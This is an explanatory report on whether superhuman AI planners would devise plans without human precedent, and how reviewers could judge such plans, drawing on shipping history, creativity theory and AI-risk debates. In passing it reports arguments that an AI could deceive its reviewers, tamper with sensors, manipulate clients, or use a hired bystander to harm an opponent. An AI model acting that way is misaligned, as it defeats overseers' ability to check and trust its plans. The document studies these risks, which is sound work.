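# Would a superhuman AI planner produce plans without human precedent?

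## What it means for a plan to have a precedent

An AI planner is a computer system that takes a goal and works out a series of actions to reach it. Some are already superhuman at particular tasks, meaning they are better than the best people at those tasks. People disagree about what plans far more capable planners will produce. Some expect strategies that no human has tried and no expert would recognise, while others expect known methods, combined faster and more patiently, and drawn from more fields than any one person masters.

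The disagreement matters most to reviewers who must approve a plan before it runs. Much of what they know about a plan's dangers comes from precedents. A precedent is an earlier human plan, method or result similar enough to the new plan that what people know about it helps them assess the new one.

Aviation law makes this dependence explicit. Under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, writes "special conditions" for a design when a "novel or unusual design feature" leaves its existing safety standards inadequate. The British counterpart, the CAA's *21.B.75 Special conditions*, measures novelty against the design practices behind the existing standards. It also allows special conditions when experience with similar products has shown that unsafe conditions may develop. Existing standards may therefore fall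 short because a design lacks precedent or because its precedents have revealed a hazard. Neither rule bars a design for being novel, but novelty leaves the regulator with more to work out.

### Four levels of novelty

A plan's components are the methods, tools, steps or ideas used as units in it. How much a reviewer can use past experience to judge a plan depends on whether its components are new, their arrangement is new, or neither is.

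| Level | What is new | What earlier experience covers |
|---|---|---|
| Known plan | Only the settings; someone has tried or published the whole | The whole plan, including how it failed |
| New combination (or recombination) | The arrangement; every component is known | Each component, but not how they act on one another |
| Modified component | The structure of a known component, changed for this plan | The old version, as far as the change leaves its behaviour alone |
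| New component | A component found nowhere in the human record | The rest of the plan |

The history of the 1950s shipping container makes it a less clear example of a new combination than it seems, although boxes, cranes, lorries and ships all existed before anyone joined them into a system.

Before containers, dockers loaded ships by hand, piece by piece. According to Levinson's *The Box That Shrank the World*, one ship that crossed from the United States to Germany in 1954 carried 194,582 separate items. In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who had made his money in trucking, sent the tanker Ideal X from Newark to Houston with 58 truck bodies on its deck. His accountants put the cost of loading at 15.8 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on an average ship.

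Boxes that moved between vehicles were old by then. Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box* describes reusable wooden boxes that a Pittsburgh shipping agent designed in 1835, which a gantry crane moved between canal boats and railway wagons. In 1929 the founders of Seatrain Lines shipped 93 loaded railway boxcars from New Orleans to Havana. The nearest precedent may be the Alaska Freight Lines service described by Ott (2014). From 1949 the company uncoupled metal vans from trucks in Seattle, sent them north by barge and coupled them to other trucks in Alaska. Described at that level of detail, McLean's scheme was close to a known plan. But the Alaskan vans seem to have travelled on their trailers, while McLean left the wheels on the dock so that the boxes could be stacked.

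The first voyage was mostly a recombination of existing equipment. Brian Cudahy, in TR News (2006), calls the Ideal X a run-of-the-mill tanker with a slotted platform added above the main deck. According to Fawcett (2021), in *Container Cranes*, the earliest cranes were adapted construction equipment. But McLean found that he needed at least 200 containers a voyage to make a profit, more than his tankers could hold.

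Container shipping required new equipment. Levinson (2017), in *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*, writes that "suitable containers, cranes, and ships did not exist", and that McLean hired engineers and naval architects to solve the problem. Keith Tantlinger, his chief engineer, gave the boxes corner posts with sockets, and steel frames let them be stacked five deep. A firm that built cranes for loggers produced a prototype dockside gantry in 90 days. In 1957 McLean's company rebuilt a cargo ship, the Gateway City, to carry 226 containers, some in racks below deck and the rest on top. The ship had its own cranes because few ports had suitable ones. According to Invention & Technology, 42 dockworkers unloaded and reloaded the ship in 14 hours, while a comparable conventional ship needed 126 workers for 84 hours. If everyone worked throughout, that is one eighteenth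 of the labour.

The best candidate for a new component is the twist lock. A crane lowered a steel frame onto the box, and cone-shaped locks at the frame's corners turned inside the sockets to grip it. The international standards body approved a version of the design in June 1967 (ANSI, 2011). The cone, the socket and the turning motion were all ancient, but any invention consists of known parts if it is divided finely enough. A reviewer does better to stop dividing where people's experience ends. Dockers had long practice with hooks and steel eyes but none with a twist lock under a loaded box, so in 1956 the lock stood at or near the top level.

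A reviewer in 1955 could have learned a good deal from the precedents about where to look for faults. In a test authorised in 1950, the U.S. Navy judged an aluminium household container structurally sound but found its lifting lugs inadequate and its roof unfit for stacking. Tantlinger redesigned the features used for lifting and stacking. In commercial use, earlier containers often made only a one-way trip, wasted space in the hold, and needed a man on a ladder to hook and unhook each corner. Levinson quotes a steamship executive who complained in 1955 that containers had been "more of a hindrance than a help". This record would have been useful as a list of faults to check, but a reviewer who rejected the whole idea because of it would have turned down a plan that worked.

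### New to whom, and new in what way

A plan can have a precedent that its reviewer doesn't know about. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who studied creativity in people and machines, calls an idea P-creative if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if nobody else in history has had it before either. Her distinction concerns the person who has the idea, but approving a plan also involves a reviewer, who may not know the same precedents as the planner. A New York shipowner who had never heard of the Alaskan vans might have thought McLean's scheme wholly untried, though he could have learned of them by writing to Seattle. If there had been no precedent, further searching would not have helped. A planner that has read more widely than its reviewer will produce many plans that surprise the reviewer but have precedents a literature search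 can find, so the reviewer's surprise is weak evidence that a precedent is missing.

People may be able to understand a plan that nobody could have predicted. Theorists use the term Vingean unpredictability for the inability to foresee the exact choices of an agent better than oneself at a task, even when one can foresee that it will succeed. Once someone explains such a choice, a competent reviewer may still be able to relate it to known components and reasons. New ideas sometimes seem "obvious" once they have arrived, as IAI's *AI Artificial Imagination* remarks, and packing cargo into big boxes now looks trivial.

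But people can understand a plan without foreseeing its consequences. The Journal of Commerce's *Container Revolution* records that the newspaper reported extensively on McLean's plans from 1954 onwards, then gave the first sailing three paragraphs. Its readers had two years to understand the scheme, which was not complicated. It was harder to foresee the dock strikes, the decade of argument over incompatible corner fittings, the rise of new ports and the decline of old ones. People can also fail entirely to recognize a plan's value, even when it is easy to carry out. Boden cites Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands.

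A plan can also be new because it arranges old parts in a new way. The management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark based a theory of why established firms struggle on the difference between new parts and new arrangements. A list of a plan's parts can leave out most of what is new about it. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Levinson writes that ports, ships, cranes, storage, trucks, trains and the shippers' own operations would all have to change. A reviewer who approved the container, the crane and the ship one at a time would have learned little about this system-wide change.

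### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The best-known classification of new ideas is also Boden's, and it only partly matches the four levels. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity produces new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space, without changing its rules. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Her example is August Kekulé's account of benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Kekulé proposed that the string could close into one, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

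*Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, restates the three kinds as operations on a search. Combination changes where a solution's structure comes from. Exploration changes the candidate solution but keeps the rules, while transformation changes the rules for which solutions are allowed.

Boden's category of combination corresponds closely to the level of new combinations. Her other categories match the levels less well, because she sorts ideas by their relation to a style of thinking, while the four levels sort plans by their relation to the human record. Exploration, for example, can produce a known plan with better settings, a new combination or a modified component. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) counts move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, as exploratory because it respected the rules of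 the game. That use of the term is correct, but a reviewer cannot learn from it whether people had played such a move before or what usually resulted.

Transformation fits the levels worst. Kekulé slightly modified one existing component, the carbon chain, yet the change had wider effects than most new components do. The twist lock was the reverse case, new hardware for the ordinary job of lifting a box. Counting a plan's unfamiliar parts is therefore a poor way to measure how far it has moved from what experts are able to think.

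Boden admits that there is no clear line between exploration and transformation. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so she counts superficial tweaks as exploration and leaves the harder cases to judgement. Deciding whether a plan adjusts a setting or modifies a component takes the same sort of judgement.

She also held that combination, the easiest kind for people, is the hardest for machines. A computer can pair stored concepts "until kingdom come", but picking out the pairings worth keeping takes world knowledge that no AI system had in 2009. Language models, which learn from an enormous body of human writing, have since weakened that premise, so her ranking may no longer hold.

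### What the rival positions predict

Two techniques explain how a machine could produce plans that no human has made. The first is search, in which a program generates many candidates, scores them, and develops the best ones further, as a chess program does when it looks ahead through moves and replies. The candidates may start from human examples or from random changes, but they survive based on their scores, and looking familiar doesn't raise a candidate's score unless someone designs the scoring that way.

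In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against itself, without examples of human play. It begins with more or less random moves and adjusts towards those that led to wins. Its opponent improves at the same pace because it is the same system. If its play comes to resemble human play, the system has rediscovered what people had already found. Self-play depends on a score that is reliable and quick to obtain, which the result of each game provides. A plan to reorganise a port comes with no such score, and a planner that can learn the score only by carrying out the plan would presumably have to rely more on what people have already tried.

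The case for plans without precedent is that people have searched only a small part of the possible plans. Human planners have short lives and small memories, and they copy one another, so the plans on record are a small and similar group among all those that would work. A planner that selects for results has no reason to stay within that group, and the better it gets, the more its best plans should differ from recorded ones. If this is right, superhuman systems should find new components, and more of them as capability grows. Systems that learn without human examples should move away from human practice and perform better as a result. Experts who have ample time to study the winning plans should still find some that they cannot explain.

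Those who expect recombination reply that the world constrains every planner. Physics, institutions and other people's reactions limit the ways of getting something done, and after centuries of trial people have found most of the useful components. They have not combined those components across fields, because nobody knows thirty fields, or checked ten thousand variants, because nobody has the patience. On this view, a superhuman plan should break down into known components, each of which a specialist should recognise. The planner's advantage should be speed, breadth and fewer mistakes, and systems that learn from scratch should keep rediscovering what people already do. The weakness of this position, as the twist lock showed, is that a defender can rescue it from any counterexample by dividing the plan into smaller components. It makes a testable prediction only if somebody fixes the size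 of the components before looking at the plan.

A third view accepts that the pieces are known but holds that recombining them on a large enough scale would itself produce something people have never had to judge. Ten components form 45 pairs that might interact, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500, not counting interactions among three or more. Precedents cover the components but a much smaller share of the pairs. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) approaches this view from the study of creativity. It asks whether AI output is real conceptual transformation or combination at scale, and points to the speed and volume of that output. It also warns that Boden's terms let people classify AI as sophisticated search, and therefore as not really creative, and therefore as safe to use. If the third view is right, that inference should fail because reviewers would correctly approve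 every part of a plan but miss faults in how the parts interact. They would miss more faults as the number of parts and fields in a plan grew, even when no single part looked strange.

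## What theory says about how a more capable planner would act

The best-known argument for plans without precedent grew out of a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls trying something similar and getting a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down when a writer imagines minds greater than his own. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that everyone would then face the same difficulty as the novelist.

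Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the difficulty into a longer argument, which has four steps:

1. A planner that is better than people at a task will make choices they cannot predict exactly.
2. In a complicated setting, its options will include some that people never considered.
3. It will know facts that people don't, and some of its plans will rely on them. People could not recognise the merit of such a plan even with the plan in front of them.
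4. The plans that matter most will be of this kind, so people cannot check them before they run.

Each step claims more than the one before it and needs a premise of its own.

### Surprising moves and predictable wins

A spectator who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all its moves. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove more generally that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives.

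Precise and consistent prediction is a high standard, though. A club player can foresee many of a grandmaster's moves, such as the obvious recaptures, and still lose to the ones he misses. A superhuman plan could likewise be routine in nineteen of its twenty steps and unpredictable only in the last.

The outcome of a more capable planner's actions is easier to predict than the actions themselves. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this by comparing the chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's predictions for any single move are the same for both players, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that surprises him is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but probably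 better than the move he had in mind if Deep Blue did.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make the same point about a newer chess engine, Stockfish 17, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they add that an observer surprised by a stronger player's move learns a new fact about chess, one that follows from the rules but that he had not worked out, although he knew them all.

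Stockfish plays with the same pieces and rules as its opponent, and it wins by choosing better among familiar moves. Vingean unpredictability is therefore equally compatible with new combinations of known components and with new components. Evidence that people cannot predict a planner does not show which kind of plan it will produce.

A strange move in chess is also easier to trust than a strange plan elsewhere, because the spectator knows that Deep Blue plays to win and so assumes its odd move is a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only that a smarter AI will achieve whatever goal it pursues. A reviewer who doesn't know the planner's goal therefore can't treat its skill as a reason to trust a strange plan.

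### Options that nobody listed

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent fits this description depends on the domain's boundaries. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable within the game, but the novice knows it won't physically overturn the board.

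The argument depends on the domain being rich, which *Rich domain* defines by two conditions, both relative to the intelligence of the people concerned. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for them to find all the best ones, and they must have no easy way to use the known mechanics to rule out particular events or achievements. The examples range in richness from tic-tac-toe as a pure game, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe against a human opponent ranks above Go, because a player can bribe or distract the opponent.

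Yudkowsky set out much of this theory on the website Arbital. Its page *Advanced agent properties* adds that a more capable planner can outdo people on a problem only if more computing power brings better solutions, whether the gains are large or small. Some hard problems don't meet this condition. If the only good solution is surrounded by equally poor ones, a searcher gets no hint of where to look, and a superhuman planner may do no better than a person.

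Yudkowsky gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Nobody supervising the game would have thought of this, even if they knew about radios. Yet radio, the internet and hired violence are all familiar, and a supervisor who saw the plan written down would understand it at once. The example therefore supports predictions of recombination across fields at least as well as it supports predictions of unrecognisable strategies.

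Surprise doesn't prove superior ability, because a program may search a part of the search space that people find difficult and still be less competent than they are overall. Yudkowsky suggests that this is true of most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things.

### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky describes a case in which a reviewer could not understand a plan even after someone laid it out. In this case, which he calls strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't and builds its strategies on them. He imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would see how running cold river water over nearby surfaces could help, but not how the machine could, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. Yudkowsky uses the example again in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons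 to expect a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He writes that an air conditioner would be "magic" to people in the thirteenth century, even if someone showed them the correct design in advance.

Even if we could not predict a plan, we could usually recognise that it works, unless it depends on knowledge we lack. Better search alone does not normally prevent this, since a chess player who loses to Stockfish can usually replay the game and see how the threats worked. Chess endgame tables, which computers build by working backwards from every checkmate, are an exception. They contain forced wins that run for hundreds of moves, and grandmasters cannot explain many of those moves. Reviewers could likewise fail to recognise that a plan works, even if they know all the relevant facts, if the only explanation for why it works is an enormous list of cases.

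Yudkowsky's example depends on nobody running the air conditioner and nobody explaining it. People in hot countries had long known that a porous clay jar keeps water cool as some of it seeps out and evaporates. Someone could have started from the jar and described a machine that lets a liquid evaporate inside a closed pipe, then squeezes the vapour until it turns back to liquid and gives up its heat outdoors. The listener might not have believed the explanation, but he could have asked for a demonstration and felt cold air within minutes.

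A planner's explanation is useful only if reviewers can rely on it. *AGI Ruin* warns that they can't, because an AI that understands its own situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people watching it. This may be right, but it concerns the planner's honesty rather than the novelty of its plans, since a dishonest planner could also mislead reviewers with a plan that closely follows precedent.

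The premise that people lack the relevant knowledge is more plausible in some fields than in others. People in the eleventh century could not have explained an air conditioner because they had no thermodynamics. Physicists today have well-tested theories of almost everything that happens at the scale of houses and machines, so a planner would probably find fewer devices at that scale that people couldn't explain. *AGI Ruin* gives the human mind as an example of a poorly understood domain, citing optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. Much of cell biology is probably poorly understood too. A planner whose plans acted on minds or cells might well use regularities that no reviewer had heard of.

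### Whether people could check the plans that matter

*AGI Ruin* applies the argument to "pivotal acts", actions big enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. If people could already carry out such an act, they would not need an AI for it. The AI must therefore know something they don't, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. Yudkowsky infers that people will not be able to work out all the results of that sequence, and that they cannot check any AGI output powerful enough to save the world.

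The inference doesn't hold in general. Someone who cannot find the prime factors of a 300-digit number can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, without trusting whoever supplied it. Yudkowsky has a better case for plans that act on the world, because their consequences depend on a system that nobody fully understands. But human plans don't meet the standard of "all the results" either. Nobody in 1956 could have worked out every effect that container shipping would have on the world's ports.

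Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered the essay point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because, he says, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. He mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, and he supports this one by appealing to practical experience.

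The air conditioner example supports him on verifying that a plan works, but not on verifying that it is harmless. Anyone can check that the machine cools by standing in front of it, but checking whether it was harmless took decades. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, partly because they neither burned nor poisoned people, unlike several of the alternatives. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not publish their argument that these gases destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Success is often easy to check because the planner has said in advance what to look for, but people can't test specifically for a harm they haven't imagined.

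Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's apparent confidence that advanced AI will be alien and will understand many things people don't. He finds it plausible that AI will understand a similar range of things slightly better than people do, or will understand less and make up for it with speed. It might learn much of how to think by predicting people, and it might build its science through explicit inquiry that people would recognise. He expects early transformative systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects. This is close to the recombination view, although it describes how a planner works more than what its plans contain.

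Christiano does not conclude that people will always be able to follow an AI's plans, and he agrees that AI systems will "ultimately be wildly superhuman". He takes seriously the possibility that an AI could manipulate sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering, even if they examined the proposed actions for a very long time. He and Yudkowsky disagree largely about the order of events. Christiano thinks that speed and low cost will let AI transform the world well before it needs a superhuman understanding of it, while Yudkowsky thinks that any AI output powerful enough to matter already depends on knowledge that people lack. After a reader questioned it, Christiano withdrew one part of his claim, that AI would make human contributions to alignment research obsolete while it was still weaker than people in many ways.

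If Christiano is right about the order, the first very capable planners should produce plans that reviewers can recognise. Reviewers could then gain years of experience with such plans, but none of it would prepare them for later plans that they could not recognise.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* also argues against the hope that people can check a complicated proposal in small pieces. This works for a formal proof because a checker can validate each step separately. General reasoning, according to the review, works by performing experiments, building models to explain the results, and using those models to decide what to do or think next. A reader may have to learn a new model before judging a sophisticated informal argument, and can't learn it from one small piece. If so, someone could be familiar with every component of a plan and still be unable to judge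 it. The review offers no measurements to support this, and neither does Christiano for his view of verification.

### Drexler's design services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler doubts that superhuman planning has to come from a single mind with goals of its own. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task. His example of planning is engineering design. One layer of the design system discusses with people what they want, and another turns the discussion into technical specifications. The core then searches for a design, using simulations to score candidates against the objectives and constraints. Drexler notes that human engineers organise design in the same general way.

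Two features of this scheme affect precedent. First, the system stores novel designs in a shared library, and experience with finished products informs later designs. The next plan to use a new component could therefore draw on a record of how it had performed. Second, people choose among several options with projected costs, benefits and risks. Drexler sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines, because quality matters more than speed in strategy and a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options instead.

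Drexler also has a partial answer to the worry about deceptive explanations. If developers optimise an adviser for results, it can improve its score by manipulating the client into following its advice. Drexler would instead score each piece of advice on the results expected if the client followed it. That score does not depend on how likely the client is to follow the advice, so the adviser gains nothing from persuasion.

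None of this guarantees familiar designs, because Drexler wants the systems to perform "creative search", which could turn up a component nobody has seen before. Under the process he proposes, people would ask about such a component before anyone built it. Developers would have to choose to adopt this process, and Drexler presents his model partly as a recommendation. He also concedes that competition may favour advice that appeals to clients over advice that helps them.

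### Limits on what any planner can work out

Drexler's design core needs a simulator, but for many plans no good simulator exists, so someone has to test them in the real world. If a treatment's effect on survival shows only after five years, a trial takes at least five years, however capable the planner is. The planner can run many trials at once, choose better ones, or look for an early sign that predicts the result, but someone still has to wait five years at least once to confirm that the sign is reliable.

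The hidden facts behind strong uncontainability would often have to come from experiments too. A planner could discover some by reanalysing published data for patterns people had missed. It would need laboratories, materials and time to discover others, and those experiments would give a reviewer some warning about which unfamiliar facts a later plan might use.

Chaotic systems set a further limit, because small measurement errors in them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate, which takes about ten halvings, extends it by only twenty. Plans that need a long chain of exact predictions, such as a scheme to change an election years ahead with one well-placed remark, are therefore much less likely to work. Plans that let the planner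 measure often and correct course, as a ship's navigator does, are less affected. Chaos thus favours a familiar style of plan, although the components could still be new.

### Training on the human record

Felin and Holweg raise another objection in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that language models predict from what people have already written, whereas people can form a theory that contradicts the available data and then act on it to produce new data. One of their examples is powered flight. Around 1900, much of the evidence and some eminent scientists were against it. The Wright brothers believed in it anyway, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and experimented. A language model trained on the texts of the time would presumably have repeated the scepticism.

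*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have already discovered. In one experiment, children, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a round-bottomed teapot, which would work. Children and adults were better than the models at picking objects like the teapot. The paper's full title ends with the words "Cannot (Yet)", and the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

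Answers to this argument predate Felin and Holweg's paper. *AGI Ruin* accepts much of the premise, arguing that words expose only a surface layer of human thought, so training a powerful system entirely on human words is hard and probably impossible. On this view, a powerful planner must have learned in some other way, and a reviewer can infer little about it from the limits of imitation. Christiano was less sure, putting the odds at roughly 50-50 that imitating human thought would still be economically competitive when transformative AI arrived. He also pointed out that many techniques lie between copying individual reasoning steps and optimising only for final outcomes.

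Developers have a practical reason to go beyond imitation. As *Critical review* explains, a model that learns only to predict text has to match British or American spelling as carefully as the facts, while one that learns only to solve the task can ignore spelling. Developers therefore start with imitation and continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The system is then no longer a simulation of human writers, though researchers still dispute how far this second stage takes it beyond what it learned from text.

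The history of flight also weakens the claim that learning from old data limits a planner to old ideas. The Wrights began with other people's figures, including Otto Lilienthal's tables of lift. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves. A system that had learned from the same tables could have corrected them the same way if it had a wind tunnel and could learn from the results. Felin and Holweg's objection is therefore much stronger against a model that only reads and writes than against one that can run tests.

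### An illustration: how often the best plan is untried

A simple model can illustrate the claim that people have searched only a small part of the possible plans. Its numbers are not estimates of anything real.

Suppose there are H known plans, and each is the best of m past trials. People have then made mH trials in all. A planner considers those known plans and U untried ones. Let the value of every trial and every untried plan be an independent draw from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the U + mH draws is equally likely to be the highest. The probability that the best plan is untried is therefore

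U / (U + mH).

This result does not depend on the shape of the distribution. With H = 1,000 and m = 10,000, people have made 10 million trials, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Untried plans considered | Probability that the best plan is untried |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 9% |
| 10 million | 50% |
| 100 million | 91% |
| 1 billion | 99% |

If a planner can consider a billion possible plans, the best one will therefore almost always have no exact precedent. It may still be only slightly better than the best plan that has one. If the values of plans follow a bell curve, the best of 10 million draws lies on average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a billion about 6.1, so considering a hundred times as many plans improves the best one by about 0.8 standard deviations. The gain can be far larger if rare plans are enormously better than ordinary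 ones.

The assumption of a single distribution favours the untried plans, because people left many plans untried when they could see that they would fail. If only one untried plan in a thousand is a serious candidate and the rest are worthless, a billion untried plans count as a million, and the probability falls from 99% to 9%. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Most untried plans closely resemble one another or something known, so a billion of them contain far fewer than a billion separate chances.

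The model also treats all untried plans alike, so it cannot be used to predict whether a planner would use new components or new combinations of existing ones. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten components from a thousand, so a planner could consider a billion untried plans every second for millions of years using only components that people already have.

### The optimiser's curse

The model assumes that the planner knows the value of every plan it considers. In practice it has only estimates, which will usually be less accurate for untried plans than for plans with a long record. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if each estimate is right on average, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, because errors in its favour helped it reach the top. The average overestimate grows with the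 number of options and the size of the errors.

A calculation with the model shows how much this can matter. Plan values still follow a bell curve, with an average of zero, and everything is measured in standard deviations of value. The calculation assumes that experience has revealed the exact values of the known plans, so the best precedent is worth about 5.3. For untried plans, it assumes that the planner's estimate equals the true value plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s. The planner's best guess at the true value is then the estimate divided by 1 + s².

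If s = 1, the errors are as large as the real differences between plans. The highest of a billion estimates will be about 8.6. A naive planner expects 8.6 from that plan and on average gets half, 4.3. A careful planner halves the estimate in advance, compares 4.3 with the precedent's 5.3, and chooses the precedent. The best plan is still almost certainly untried, but the planner cannot tell which one it is.

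An untried plan is the better choice, on average, only when s is below about 0.56. With 10 million untried plans instead of a billion, the best untried plan is on average no better than the best precedent even with no error, so any error makes the precedent the better choice. These thresholds apply to a bell curve, and a distribution with more extreme values would give different ones.

A more capable planner should make smaller errors in its estimates, so greater capability can lead it away from precedent even if it considers no more plans. Testing has a similar effect. Suppose the planner, still with s = 1, runs an exact trial of each of the thousand untried plans with the highest estimates. The best of these will be worth about 5.8 on average, more than the precedent is worth. A careful planner should therefore depart from human practice soonest where trials are quick, cheap and reliable.

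## What studies of human invention show about new combinations

People rarely invent new components, by the measures researchers have applied to patents. It is fair to judge an AI planner against that rate, since a machine that only recombined known parts would be doing what most human inventors do.

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. Examiners label each patent with codes for the technological capabilities that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, and many are specific. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring or testing with superconductors above 30 kelvin (about −243 °C). If no existing code or combination of codes captures what is new about an invention, examiners create a new code.

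An invention can introduce a new patent code, join existing codes in a new way, or reuse a combination already on record. *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact* (2015) describes these outcomes as a new unit of capability, a new combination and a refinement. The first two match this report's levels of new component and new combination. A refinement may be either a known plan with new settings or a modified component, and patent codes do not show which.

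Until about 1870, the numbers of codes, combinations and patents all grew at a similar exponential rate. In the first decades almost every patent introduced a new code, partly because inventors were patenting technologies that already existed. After 1870 new codes appeared much more slowly, while new combinations kept pace with patents. Across the whole period, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination and 40% reused an old one. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12% now.

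Youn and colleagues estimate that about 150,000 codes existed by the late nineteenth century, so only roughly 11,000 have been added since. The Patent Office granted more than seven million patents between 1900 and 2010. Even if each of those later codes first appeared on a different patent, fewer than one patent in 500 introduced one. Most old codes are still in use, with 89% appearing on patents applied for since 2000.

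The result doesn't seem to depend on the classification system. *Sources of inventive novelty* compares the American codes with the more finely divided Cooperative Patent Classification and finds that inventions with previously unseen technologies are "very rare" under both.

### What patent codes miss

When patent examiners create a code, they also add it to every earlier patent that used the same capability. This keeps two centuries of records consistent, but it means a technology is dated to its earliest crude version. The newest technologies may not have codes yet, so the records could understate recent novelty, though this delay can't explain a slowdown that began around 1870.

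Inventions that use new principles can also be filed under existing patent codes. The jet engine joined a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, all of which engineers had built before. A classifier who looked only at the parts would have filed it as a new combination and missed the new way of driving an aircraft. The European Patent Office uses the delay before a new technology gets its own code to look for trends. Its *Combinational inventions* explains how analysts can spot such technologies by searching for unusual combinations of existing codes.

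Patents also cover pieces of a system more often than the system itself. American law limits each patent to one invention made of closely related technologies, so the Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" covers a method of control, not the whole aeroplane. Most plans for reorganising a port or fighting an epidemic are never submitted for a patent. The patent figures are therefore better evidence about devices than about the large plans that worry reviewers most.

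Researchers who analyze inventions by hand find even fewer exceptions. According to the review *Scientific Creativity*, one analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions found that every one could be described as a combination. *Scientific Creativity* adds that even discoveries Boden would call exploratory or transformational, such as Einstein's special theory of relativity, combine existing representations. A result of 200 out of 200 may only mean that the analyst divided each case finely enough, as someone could with the twist lock. Patent codes are stronger evidence because examiners assign them for legal purposes, not to show whether invention is combinatorial.

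### More combinations than anyone can test

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) gives the standard explanation for why invention doesn't run out of material even though new components are so scarce. Its model treats research like a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties. Each successful cross joins the stock, and researchers can then cross it with everything else.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1% of pairs are viable. Researchers test every pair, add the 49 that work, and repeat the process with the larger set. The first two rows below come from that example, and the rest continue the same arithmetic.

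| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | New viable ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 |

If researchers can test only 10,000 pairs a round, from the third round they add 100 ideas each time, however many pairs remain untested. Progress then depends entirely on how fast they can test. Weitzman likewise concludes that the ultimate limit on economic growth is the ability to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones.

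The number of untested combinations grows much faster when a plan has more than two parts. A thousand known methods form 499,500 pairs but about 8.25 trillion sets of five. If a thousand teams each tested one combination a day, they would finish the pairs in 500 days and the sets of five in about 23 million years.

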